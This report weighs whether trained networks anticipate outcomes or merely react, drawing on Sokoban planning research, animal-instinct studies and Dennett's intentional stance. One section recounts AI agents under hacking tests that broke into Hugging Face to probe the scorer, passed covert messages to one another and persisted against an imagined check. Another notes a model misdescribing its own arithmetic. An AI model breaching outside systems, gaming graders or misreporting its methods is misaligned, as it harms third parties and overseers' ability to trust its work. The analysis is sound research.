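# Attributing anticipation and memory to trained systems

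## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People who work with artificial neural networks often describe them in terms borrowed from human psychology. They say, for example, that a game-playing program "saw the trap coming" or that a navigation program "remembered where it had been". The dispute is over when these descriptions are justified. Since before computers existed, psychologists and biologists have explained much animal behaviour by instinct, habit or learned links between a stimulus and a response, without saying that the animal expects an outcome or recalls an event. These rival explanations can also be offered for a trained system, meaning a neural network whose behaviour came from training rather than from rules somebody wrote by hand.

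In the puzzle Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push may leave the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) drew levels by hand to study how a network that plays Sokoban arrives at its routes. In one level, the shortest way to bring the upper-left box to a target runs down through a corridor, but a box pushed into the corridor blocks it. The player then cannot reach the left side of the box, where it must stand to push the box to the target, nor can it reach a second box and target in the lower-left corner. The network settles on a longer route that avoids the corridor.

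One observer says the network saw that the short route would trap the box, while another says that this board pattern triggers this move. Both are right about the single episode, but they need to see what the network does on other boards to find out which description is better.

Suppose someone opens a gap in a wall on the far side of the level, so that the player can reach the left of the plugged corridor another way. The squares around the corridor look the same, but pushing the box in no longer does any harm. A network that saw the trap should now take the short route, but if the look of the corridor triggers the detour, the network should still take the detour. Now suppose a level in which a push does the same damage, but the walls are arranged in a way that never appeared in training. A network that works out consequences should avoid the push, while one that only reacts to the familiar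 arrangement should make it. So it counts against "it saw the trap" if the network avoids harmless corridors or walks into unfamiliar traps, and it counts against "the pattern triggers the move" if the network's choice changes with the consequence while the pattern stays the same.

There is a way for the second observer to wriggle out. A board with a gap in the far wall is, after all, a different pattern, and perhaps that pattern triggers the short route. Taken far enough, this defence only repeats that the network's moves depend on the board, which nobody denies. Some arithmetic shows why it cannot go all the way. On a grid with 30 open squares, the player and four boxes can stand in about 710,000 different arrangements. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps, enough to visit every arrangement of roughly 350 such layouts once, and the walls differ from level to level.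 A list of boards with a move beside each one is therefore out. The triggers have to be general rules that also cover boards the network has never met, and general rules go wrong in places that an experimenter can look for. (The first observer can wriggle too, by saying after every blunder that the network failed to see the trap that time. Both observers should commit themselves before the test.)

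Bush and colleagues name the same rival explanation, "complex learned heuristics". They tested it by examining the network's internals and concluded that the network plans.

### A current case

The same choice of words came up in the summer of 2026 over a security incident, where it mattered more than it does for a puzzle game. While OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, language models that act by running commands on a computer, on a set of hacking tasks, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the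 implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test, rather than by stealing answer keys.

This claim has to be about the agents, because an attack has no motives. Taken at face value, it means that the agents had some internal state that represented the scorer and what they might learn about it, and that this state steered them towards Hugging Face. If so, giving the agents the scorer's source code should have made most of them lose interest in the attack, while giving them only a list of answers should not have satisfied them. If the attack came instead from a habit of prying into any server within reach, neither the code nor the answers should have made much difference.

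The direct evidence is the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working on a task. The investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag each with every reason it gave. Getting information about the scorer, or access to it, was a reason in 97 transcripts, and finding solutions or other agents' recorded attempts was a reason in 89, so the tags alone hardly separate the two motives. The word "primarily" rests on a further judgement by the tagging agents, which ranked understanding the scorer first for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or recorded attempts first for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, that they had no time to check the tags closely, and that the tagging model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading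 about. That model was also one of those that took part in the attack. The evidence for ranking the motives is therefore thin, but there is decent evidence for the weaker claim that the scorer figured in nearly every agent's written reasoning.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Two days before the attack, they already had a method for producing correct answers. According to the investigators, they carried on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached in a forbidden way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so how it really worked cannot by itself explain why they carried on. Someone who prefers to explain the behaviour by triggers can still say that it was set off by the published paper in which the agents had read about the check. They would then need to explain how one passage of text set off days of varied work that all addressed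 the same imaginary obstacle.

Cotra defended the talk of motives in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the *Ajeya Cotra* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. They contrasted a tic, an inclination that training has rewarded and that appears whenever there is an opportunity, with plans and backup plans based on a detailed picture of what the grader will do. Cotra thinks the incident involved both. She reads OpenAI's own report as suggesting that training had rewarded some of the pieces, such as leaving messages for other agents in a place not meant for them. But she argues that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. This rules out a single trained routine for the whole plan, but leaves open how much of it was a chain of smaller routines, each triggering the next.

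Rerunning the agents with one thing changed would be the most helpful experiment. Cotra wanted such reruns to answer a related question, whether the hacking theme of the tasks mattered or only that many were impossible. Nobody could do them, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved. The results would matter in practice because developers can hope to train away a habit or remove the one opening that triggers it, whereas agents that want to know how the scorer works would presumably look for another way to find out.

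### What a network is made of

A neural network is a calculation in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, and in the systems discussed here they stay fixed while the network is in use. Its *activations* are the numbers its units take on for a particular input. The Sokoban network has the same weights on every board but different activations on each, so a claim that it saw a particular trap on a particular board is a claim about its activations.

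The network learned by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a network tries moves and receives a numerical reward based on the results, and a training procedure adjusts its weights so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. Some systems trained this way, such as MuZero, also contain an explicit model of the environment, a component that predicts what the world will look like after a given action. MuZero searches through its model's predictions before it acts. Its designers built in this planning, so nobody needs to look for hidden planning in it. The Sokoban network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no such component. The dispute is over whether training produced something that does the same job.

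Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the network has received so far. The term doesn't favor either observer's view, because the two can agree on every probability and still disagree about how the network computes it.

Two designs come up often. A *recurrent network* carries a state forward from one step to the next and has to compress whatever it retains of its past into that state. In the Sokoban network, the state consists of 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares on the grid, in each of three layers. The network updates these numbers three times per move and carries them over to the next move. A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, stores activations for each earlier piece of text in its context, the stretch of text it is working on. When it produces the next piece, it draws on all of these activations, giving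 more weight to some than to others.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. Bush and colleagues asked, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. That makes five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The probe takes the 32 activations $g$ at that square and computes a score for each answer $k$,

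$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 numbers that the probe has learned for that answer. The highest score wins. Five lists of 32 make 160 numbers in all, and the small size is deliberate: a large probe might work out the answer by itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. For the same reason Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board. If those do as well, the information was lying in plain view and the network need not have computed anything.

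Even a good probe only shows that the information is there. The network may make no use of it. To find that out researchers carry out an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs. In Sokoban they can add the probe's own list for an answer to the activations at a square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which should push the network towards treating that answer as true, and then watch where the boxes go. Adding a random list of about the same size serves as the control, since any large enough disturbance might change the moves.

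*Ablation* disables part of a network, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to find out what the network can no longer do. (Researchers also use the word for rerunning a whole experiment with one ingredient removed, which is what Cotra meant by it.) *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. For example, an experimenter could run the network on two versions of the corridor level, one with the gap in the far wall and one without, and copy the activations at the corridor squares from the harmless version into the run on the dangerous one. If the network now pushes the box into the corridor, those activations encoded the difference between safe and unsafe. If it still takes the detour, the difference is encoded either elsewhere or in several places.

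All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which activations to look at. Single units are often a poor guide because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*. A feature is a unit, or a direction (a weighted mix of many units), that responds to one recognisable thing. One tool for finding features in language models is the *transcoder*, a second network trained to reproduce what one part of the original does, with only a few of its many units active at a time. This restriction tends to make each unit respond to something a person can name. The transcoder never matches the original perfectly, so researchers need to check what they find in it by intervening on the original network.

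### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that the network saw the trap may mean that this description helps predict its moves, that something inside it represents the blocked corridor and affects what it does, or that it has conscious experience. The rest of this report leaves aside experience, which is a separate question, much as researchers explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious.

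Predicting a system's behavior and describing its inner workings are easier to confuse. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs is mostly a matter of successful prediction, a position known as the intentional stance. But a description can succeed at one and fail at the other. With enough pattern rules, a network could behave so that "it saw the trap" reliably predicted its moves on every board anyone tried, even though nothing inside it represented a blocked corridor. Or a probe might find the blocked corridor represented in the activations, while interventions on that representation changed nothing. The network would then contain the information, but its behavior would have other causes.

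Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a related distinction between "deep" concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, and "shallow" ones, such as belief and desire, which depend little on it. He also argues that it is too quick to dismiss talk of a language model's mind on the grounds that the model is just a statistical algorithm or just predicts the next word, because a system can have true descriptions at several levels. The Sokoban network supports this last point. Both observers accept that the network only does arithmetic, so that fact does not help to decide between their accounts.

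Anticipation is probably one of the deep concepts. If it requires a present state that stands for a future outcome, then two networks with the same policy could differ in whether they have it, and watching them play would not reveal the difference. The investigators of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had messages, transcripts and chains of thought, all produced by the agents, but they could not run the main model or intervene on its activations. Their evidence is therefore far from enough to establish such a state.

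## Explaining behaviour by stimulus and response, habit and instinct

The observer who says that a board pattern triggers the move could have any of several theories in mind, some of which explain far more behaviour than others. None of them requires an internal state that represents an outcome.

The weakest explanation of this kind is a *fixed map* from input to action. Whenever the system receives stimulus $S$, it produces response $B$, or picks among several responses with fixed probabilities, regardless of what happened earlier. The knee-jerk reflex comes close to being a fixed map. A fixed map cannot explain why an animal gets better at something, or why it acts differently at different times when it perceives exactly the same thing.

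Several such links in a row make what the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen called a *reaction chain*. Each response changes what the animal perceives, and the new perception triggers the next response. *Flexible neural control of transition points within the egg-laying behavioral sequence* describes one in fruit flies. The fly walks about and tastes the surface, bends its abdomen to touch it, then burrows in and expels the egg. Touch-sensitive hairs at the tip of the abdomen help control the step from bending to burrowing. The egg ends up in a suitable place even though the fly responds at each step only to what it senses at that moment.

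A *fixed action pattern* needs even less guidance, because one cue (the *releaser*) sets off a whole routine. *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* defines it as a complex sequence of unlearned movements that is triggered by an external stimulus, influenced by motivation and hardly affected by feedback. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz found the classic example in the greylag goose. When a goose sees an egg outside its nest, it stretches out its neck, puts its beak over the egg and draws it back, swinging the beak from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away. According to *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, if somebody quickly pulls the egg out from under the beak, the goose continues the rolling movement all the way to the nest and still makes the final tucking movement.

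This fits William James's 1887 definition of instinct, which Müller quotes in *Hardwired Programs*, as an ability to act so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. But the goose's persistence after the egg is gone is weaker evidence for a lack of foresight than it seems, since a batter who swings at a ball will also finish the swing after the ball has dropped out of reach. We can infer from it that the movement runs without much correction once it has begun, but not what started it. Later ethologists also doubted how fixed these patterns are, and many now prefer the term *modal* action patterns, which allows for differences between individuals.

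### The wasp that repeats itself

The best-known story about instinct concerns a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes inside, as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in again. In the usual telling, this happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

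Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote popular books about the brain. One of the works Wooldridge listed as a reference tells the same story and, in the same paragraph, reports an American wasp that pulled her prey straight in after several repetitions, which Wooldridge left out. Henri Fabre, who devised the test, had mixed results in 1879. The wasps of one colony always repeated the routine, those of another stopped after two or three attempts or a little later, and a wasp he tested in a third place repeated it every time.

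Jane Brockmann's test of 31 wasps in the 1980s also gave mixed results. She moved the prey to 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from one of the other positions, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also have a use. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to grip the prey, and Brockmann thought the visit was almost certainly a safeguard against prey getting stuck in the entrance.

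Keijzer concludes that the story misrepresents wasps, and the numbers support this, but they don't show that the wasps that escaped the loop understood anything. If each step always triggered the next in the same way, the loop would repeat forever, so something in those wasps must have changed between visits. A response that weakens a little each time it occurs would be enough to explain the escape. Similarly, seeing a trained network get stuck in a loop in one setting, or escape from one once, is poor evidence of whether it is a mere automaton.

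### Habits and cached values

With learning, these accounts can explain much more behaviour. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, distinguish two things psychologists may mean by a habit. One is a *chunk*, a series of actions performed together so often that a person chooses it as a whole, as in tying shoelaces. The other is a *cached value*, a stored number for how well an action has turned out. A commuter with cached values has learned that turning left at a certain junction is good, but not which street the turn leads to.

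A standard rule for learning such values, called Q-learning, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the next situation. The maximum is the highest stored value among the actions available in $s'$. The bracket is the gap between the outcome (the reward plus that maximum) and the current stored value, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the learner closes. Suppose an action has a stored value of 2, brings no reward, and leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 7. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the stored value rises to $2 + 0.1 \times (0 + 7 - 2) = 2.5$.

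The learner uses the value of the next situation only after reaching it. To choose, it compares cached values and picks an action with a high one. A planner would calculate the values when choosing, using a model of what each action leads to. Morris and Cushman admit that the line between the two is not always sharp, since Q-learning involves minimal prospection during its updates. In their experiments, people relied on cached values and chunks at the same time, so evidence for one kind of habit does not exclude the other.

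### How a tool becomes valuable

Cached values reach back from a reward to much earlier actions through *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a cue that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn to do things that produce only the click. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used a model of learning that stores two kinds of number. One, $v_{S\to B}$, is the value of making response $B$ to stimulus $S$. The other, $w_S$, is the value that stimulus $S$ has acquired as a reward in its own right. After the animal has met $S$, done $B$ and arrived at a new stimulus $S'$, both change:

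$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha_v\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B}),$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S).$$

The term $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone, while $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ are learning rates. Without $w$, the first equation describes plain stimulus-response learning, in which only an immediate reward can strengthen a response. The animal then chooses among responses with probability

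$$\Pr(S \to B) = \frac{e^{\beta v_{S\to B}}}{\sum_{B'} e^{\beta v_{S\to B'}}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that it sticks more closely to the response with the highest value.

A few trials worked by hand show how value spreads backwards from the food to earlier steps. Lind set both learning rates to 0.2, the starting $v$ to 1 and the large food reward to 6. (The figures here start every $w$ at 0 and ignore Lind's small penalty for acting.) An animal takes a tool, comes to an apparatus, uses the tool on it and gets the food. On the first trial the apparatus is worth nothing, so the value of taking the tool drops from 1 to 0.8, but the food then raises the apparatus's own value to 1.2. Because the apparatus now has value, the value of taking the tool rises to 0.88 on the second trial. On the third it reaches about 1.14, and with enough practice it approaches 6. By then the animal values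 taking the tool almost as much as the food, though it stores nothing about what the tool is for.

### Ravens that pass up a treat

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, reported behaviour that seems to require more than stimulus and response, habit or instinct to explain. They taught ravens to open a baited apparatus with a stone, and to exchange a token (a bottle cap) with a person for food. Later, while the apparatus or the person was out of sight, each bird could pick one object from a tray that held the useful item and three useless ones. It could use the object only after a delay. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the bird could eat at once. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each condition, though one later dropped out of the tool tests because she had found a way to open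 the apparatus without the stone.

The order of the experiments matters for what follows, so the table gives them as the researchers ran them.

| Experiment | Wait before use | Small treat on the tray | Tool chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 2 | 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 4 | almost none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

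When the tray held the treat but no useful item, the birds always took the treat. So when they passed it up in other trials, they did so for the tool or token, and they did this more reliably when the wait was short. Kabadayi and Osvath offer two arguments against a lower-level explanation. Each bird chose correctly on its first trial in every condition, eight first trials in all, which they take to rule out a habit formed during the tests. They also argue that if the item had merely become valuable in itself, the birds would have chosen it equally often whatever the delay.

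The first argument does not account for the training. Each bird had exchanged a token for food 35 times before the first test in the token condition, which gave the token ample opportunity to become a conditioned reinforcer. The birds had also had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless.

Lind simulated 500 animals in this study and another 500 in an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. The apes learned to get a reward with a tube or a hook. Then, while the apparatus was blocked, they chose between the working tool and three useless objects, left the room, and returned one or fourteen hours later. The simulated animals could not imagine any outcome, yet they chose the useful objects well above chance, which was 20 or 25 percent depending on the number of objects offered. The simulations also reproduced several differences between the experiments.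 Simulated apes did worse than simulated ravens because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand which objects were useless. The simulated apes' success also fell when the tool changed from tube to hook.

The choice of the tool depends on conditioned reinforcement, $w$. Suppose learning has run its full course, so that taking the tool has a value of 6, taking the small treat 2 and taking any of the three useless objects 0. With Lind's setting of $\beta = 1$, the choice formula gives the tool a probability of about 97 percent. Without $w$, the tool's value is 0 because picking it up never brings food directly, and the formula gives the treat a probability of about 65 percent and the tool only 9 percent. Lind's simulations without $w$ failed in the same way, so plain stimulus-response learning cannot explain either study.

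The simulation did not match the animals' behaviour perfectly. It underestimated how often the ravens chose the tool. It also predicted that they would almost never choose the small treat over the token, but the real birds did so on 15 of 56 trials, so the simulated ravens showed more self-control than the real ones. The fit was worst in a control where apes that came back with the hook found the reward without having to use it. Two apes new to the study brought the hook on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Mulcahy and Call took this low score as a sign that the other apes had planned. Lind replies that the link between hook and reward was harder to learn in the control. That may be right, but the model as it stood did not produce the low score.

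As for the delay, Lind points out that choosing the useful item led to a reward every time in experiment 4 but only every second time in the others, which would raise the item's stored value. That cannot explain the first trial of experiment 4, which every bird got right before any quick reward had arrived. But there were only seven first trials, and birds that still chose as they had in experiment 3 would get all seven right about one time in nine. The birds had also collected more rewards overnight in experiment 2, and in experiment 4 they walked past the apparatus or the person on the way to the tray, a cue they had lacked before.

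Lind concludes that associative learning cannot be ruled out as a full explanation of both studies. This is a claim that such learning could produce the results, which is weaker than claiming that it did so in the ravens. The same distinction matters in research on food-storing birds. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, describe two models built by Johanni Brea and colleagues, one that replays past experiences and one that only links cues with motivational states such as hunger. Both matched the behaviour of real birds, so the match does not show which account is correct. Some researchers would favour the lower account in such cases, following a rule known as Morgan's Canon.

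### From animals to trained networks

These accounts need adjusting before they apply to networks. An animal keeps learning while it is tested, whereas a network with fixed weights can use the values it learned in training but cannot revise them by the rules above, unless training has also produced a way to do so in the activations. Any network that responds only to its current input is also a fixed map from input to output, even if it works out consequences along the way, so calling it a map does not show that its behaviour is stimulus-response. A stimulus-response account of a network has to be a claim that its intermediate steps lead from features of the input to an action without representing an outcome.

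Instinct in James's sense has a close counterpart in trained networks. Evolution presumably kept the goose's rolling movement because geese that made it lost fewer eggs. That benefit explains why the movement exists, even if nothing in the goose represents a rescued egg. Similarly, a Sokoban network may avoid plugging corridors because doing so reduced its reward in training, without representing a plugged corridor as something about to happen. The behaviour's purpose would then lie in how training shaped the weights. The goose example also suggests deleting a box halfway through a long push to see whether the network keeps walking along the route as if the box were still there.

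Lind thinks a network can achieve a great deal using stored values alone, and cites programs that reached human level in video games and beat masters at Go and chess. The video-game program is a fair example, but the Go and chess programs combined learned values with an explicit search through possible future moves, so we can't infer from their victories how well a system can play without looking ahead.

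### Arithmetic by many small rules

Researchers can sometimes tell which account is right by examining a model's internals, and in one case they found something closer to the lower account. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked how language models answer short sums. A model might have learned a general procedure, like the column addition taught in schools, or memorised the answers. They used activation patching to find the parts of several models that mattered for the answer, and then examined single units in those parts.

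Neither guess was right. The researchers found many units that each responded to a simple pattern in the problem, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that went with that pattern. In an invented example, for 47 + 38, one unit might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers ending in 5. Neither unit could settle the answer alone, but both would favour 85. Disabling the units whose patterns fitted a given sum reduced the model's accuracy on it much more than disabling other units did. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

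Later work complicates this picture without overturning it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent whole numbers along a helix. They argue that the models add by combining positions on the helix, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. This method is more unified than a set of separate rules, though the two descriptions may partly be of the same units at different levels of detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model then combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one.

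So a system can solve sums it has probably never seen without following the procedure a person would naturally attribute to it, and it can describe its own method incorrectly. The three studies weaken the inference from good answers to a general procedure. But they cannot show whether a network that plays Sokoban looks ahead, because they all concern sums answered in one go, without written working, and nothing in a sum corresponds to a future event.

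### What these accounts get wrong if a system looks ahead

Cached values lag behind changes in the world. Soon after the raven study appeared, psychologists Alex Taylor and Jonathan Redshaw objected in Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* that the birds might simply have linked the tool with good food. Redshaw proposed destroying the apparatus in front of the bird. Another test, already used with apes, is to offer a second tool to an animal that has one. The second tool should be just as attractive by association but brings no further benefit.

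Lind's equations predict what the bird will do when the apparatus is broken, provided that the wreck is out of sight when the bird chooses. Suppose taking the tool has its full value of 6 and the small treat is worth 2. The bird should still take the tool at first, because nothing has yet changed the stored value. Each fruitless trip then removes a fifth of the tool's remaining value, which falls below that of the treat only after the fifth trip. A bird that works out what the tool will lead to should take the treat the first time. Reward-change tests and two-step tasks, which psychologists have used on rats and people, rely on the same lag.

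A network with fixed weights should not adjust to the change even after five trips. If the Sokoban network avoids the corridor because of a stored value tied to how the corridor looks, it should still be taking the detour a thousand attempts after someone opens the gap in the far wall.

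## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

Suppose the Sokoban network drops its detour as soon as someone opens the gap in the far wall. An observer would probably say that it wants the box on the target and now believes the corridor is safe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why such explanations work so well, and whether their success makes them true. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

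The *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock breaks or, in Dennett's example, is filled with liquid helium. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to perceive, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. In chess, this rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

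The design stance helps less with a trained network than with a clock, because developers know what they rewarded but did not specify how the network should earn the reward. Anyone with the weights and enough time can take the physical stance and do the arithmetic, but this gives no quick way to tell which of a thousand new boards will cause trouble. These limits make the intentional stance attractive, whether or not it is correct.

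Dennett applies this kind of explanation even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He admits that this is a degenerate case. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected differently, so its states concern heat only because somebody wired it to a boiler. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and so ties its states more firmly to one subject. Dennett finds no point in this series of improvements at which real beliefs begin.

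To the worry that if a thermostat has beliefs, everything does, Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives us no new predictions about something like a lectern. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

### The pattern the Martians miss

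Perhaps people explain behaviour by beliefs only because they cannot work it out from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they understand us as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They predict Wall Street's closing prices days ahead by following every particle there, without using the idea of a belief.

Dennett thinks the Martians would still miss something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see that all of these are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a real regularity. In a second story, a human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone to bring wine and drive carefully.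 The human predicts that a car with two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea of a real pattern more exact. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few strays, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

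More than one pattern can pass this test in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. If both get rich, both patterns are real. So even if the Sokoban network's moves contain a real pattern of beliefs and goals, the pattern of triggers can also be real.

### From good predictions to real beliefs

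Dennett's reasoning, put as an argument, has four premises:

1. Describing the system by beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations.
2. This gives us predictions we did not already have, from a description much shorter than a record of the behaviour.
3. A description that achieves this has found a real pattern in the behaviour.
4. Having beliefs and goals consists in showing such a pattern.

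It follows that the system has beliefs and goals.

According to Dennett, the philosophers he is arguing with all accept that talk of beliefs predicts human behaviour well, but they disagree about whether beliefs are real. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern in behaviour exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are real, but that this requires matching structures in the brain and not just a pattern in behaviour. Paul Churchland denies that there are any beliefs.

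The argument depends mostly on the claim that having beliefs consists in showing the pattern, which is closer to a proposal about what "belief" means than to a finding. Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour from a matching pattern in the brain that might produce it. He considers the first beyond doubt and the second likely in some version. He expects the second mainly because a brain with finite parts copes with endless new situations, and the only known system of representation that could manage this resembles a language. So someone could accept the whole argument and still know nothing about how the system works inside, including whether it has the kind of state that anticipation probably requires.

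### Scoring goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance. A *device* is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by what it tries to achieve. The observer sees only the inputs $x$ and the outputs $y$, and asks how probable each family of descriptions makes those outputs:

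$$M_d(y|x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y|x), \qquad M_g(y|x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y|x).$$

Here $d(y|x)$ is the probability that rule $d$ gives to the outputs, and $\pi_u(y|x)$ is the probability that they would come from something pursuing goal $u$ with occasional mistakes. The weights $w$ say how plausible each rule or goal was beforehand. In the most general version, a description $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves it. If the observer starts out undecided between the two families, Bayes' rule gives

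$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,x,y) = \frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)}.$$

In an invented example, a network makes ten moves on a grid and ends in the lower-left corner. The hypothesis that it is heading for the corner takes 5 bits to state and gives each move a probability of 0.9. The rule "go straight until you meet a wall, then turn" takes 2 bits and gives each move a probability of 0.5. The goal hypothesis scores $2^{-5} \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0109$ and the rule scores $2^{-2} \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.00024$, so the goal hypothesis has a probability of about 0.98. The rule began with an eightfold advantage because it was shorter, but lost it by the fourth move.

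Somebody then notices a line of red tiles leading to the corner. The rule "step onto the next red tile" takes 6 bits and, like the goal, gives each move a probability of 0.9. Adding this rule to the devices lowers the goal's probability to about 0.66, even though the network has done nothing new. If the rule took only 4 bits, the goal's probability would drop to about 0.33. Moving the tiles would help to decide between the goal and the tile rule, but another thousand moves along the current tiles would not, because both predict each of those moves equally well.

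Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a small walled grid, with four coloured balloons as the goals. The rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square directly ahead. This gives 24 possible situations and roughly 280 trillion tables that assign one move to each situation. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the moves' probabilities, so lower is better, and a score one point lower means the moves were about 2.7 times as probable.

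| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

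Most of the results match what a person would say. A simple rule explains the triangle that turned at walls much better than a desire to avoid walls does. The trip to the blue balloon, though slow, still counts as an agent's behaviour, because the balloon was hard to reach and a system following a simple rule would probably not have reached it.

The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the candidates. For the triangle that switched balloons, Orseau and colleagues let the goal change partway through. With a fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14, and the device would have scored better. For the random triangle, the formula gives the device a probability of 0.92, but guessing at random among four moves would have scored about 138.6, better than either the device or the agent. A high probability means only that one family did better than the other, and both may have done poorly.

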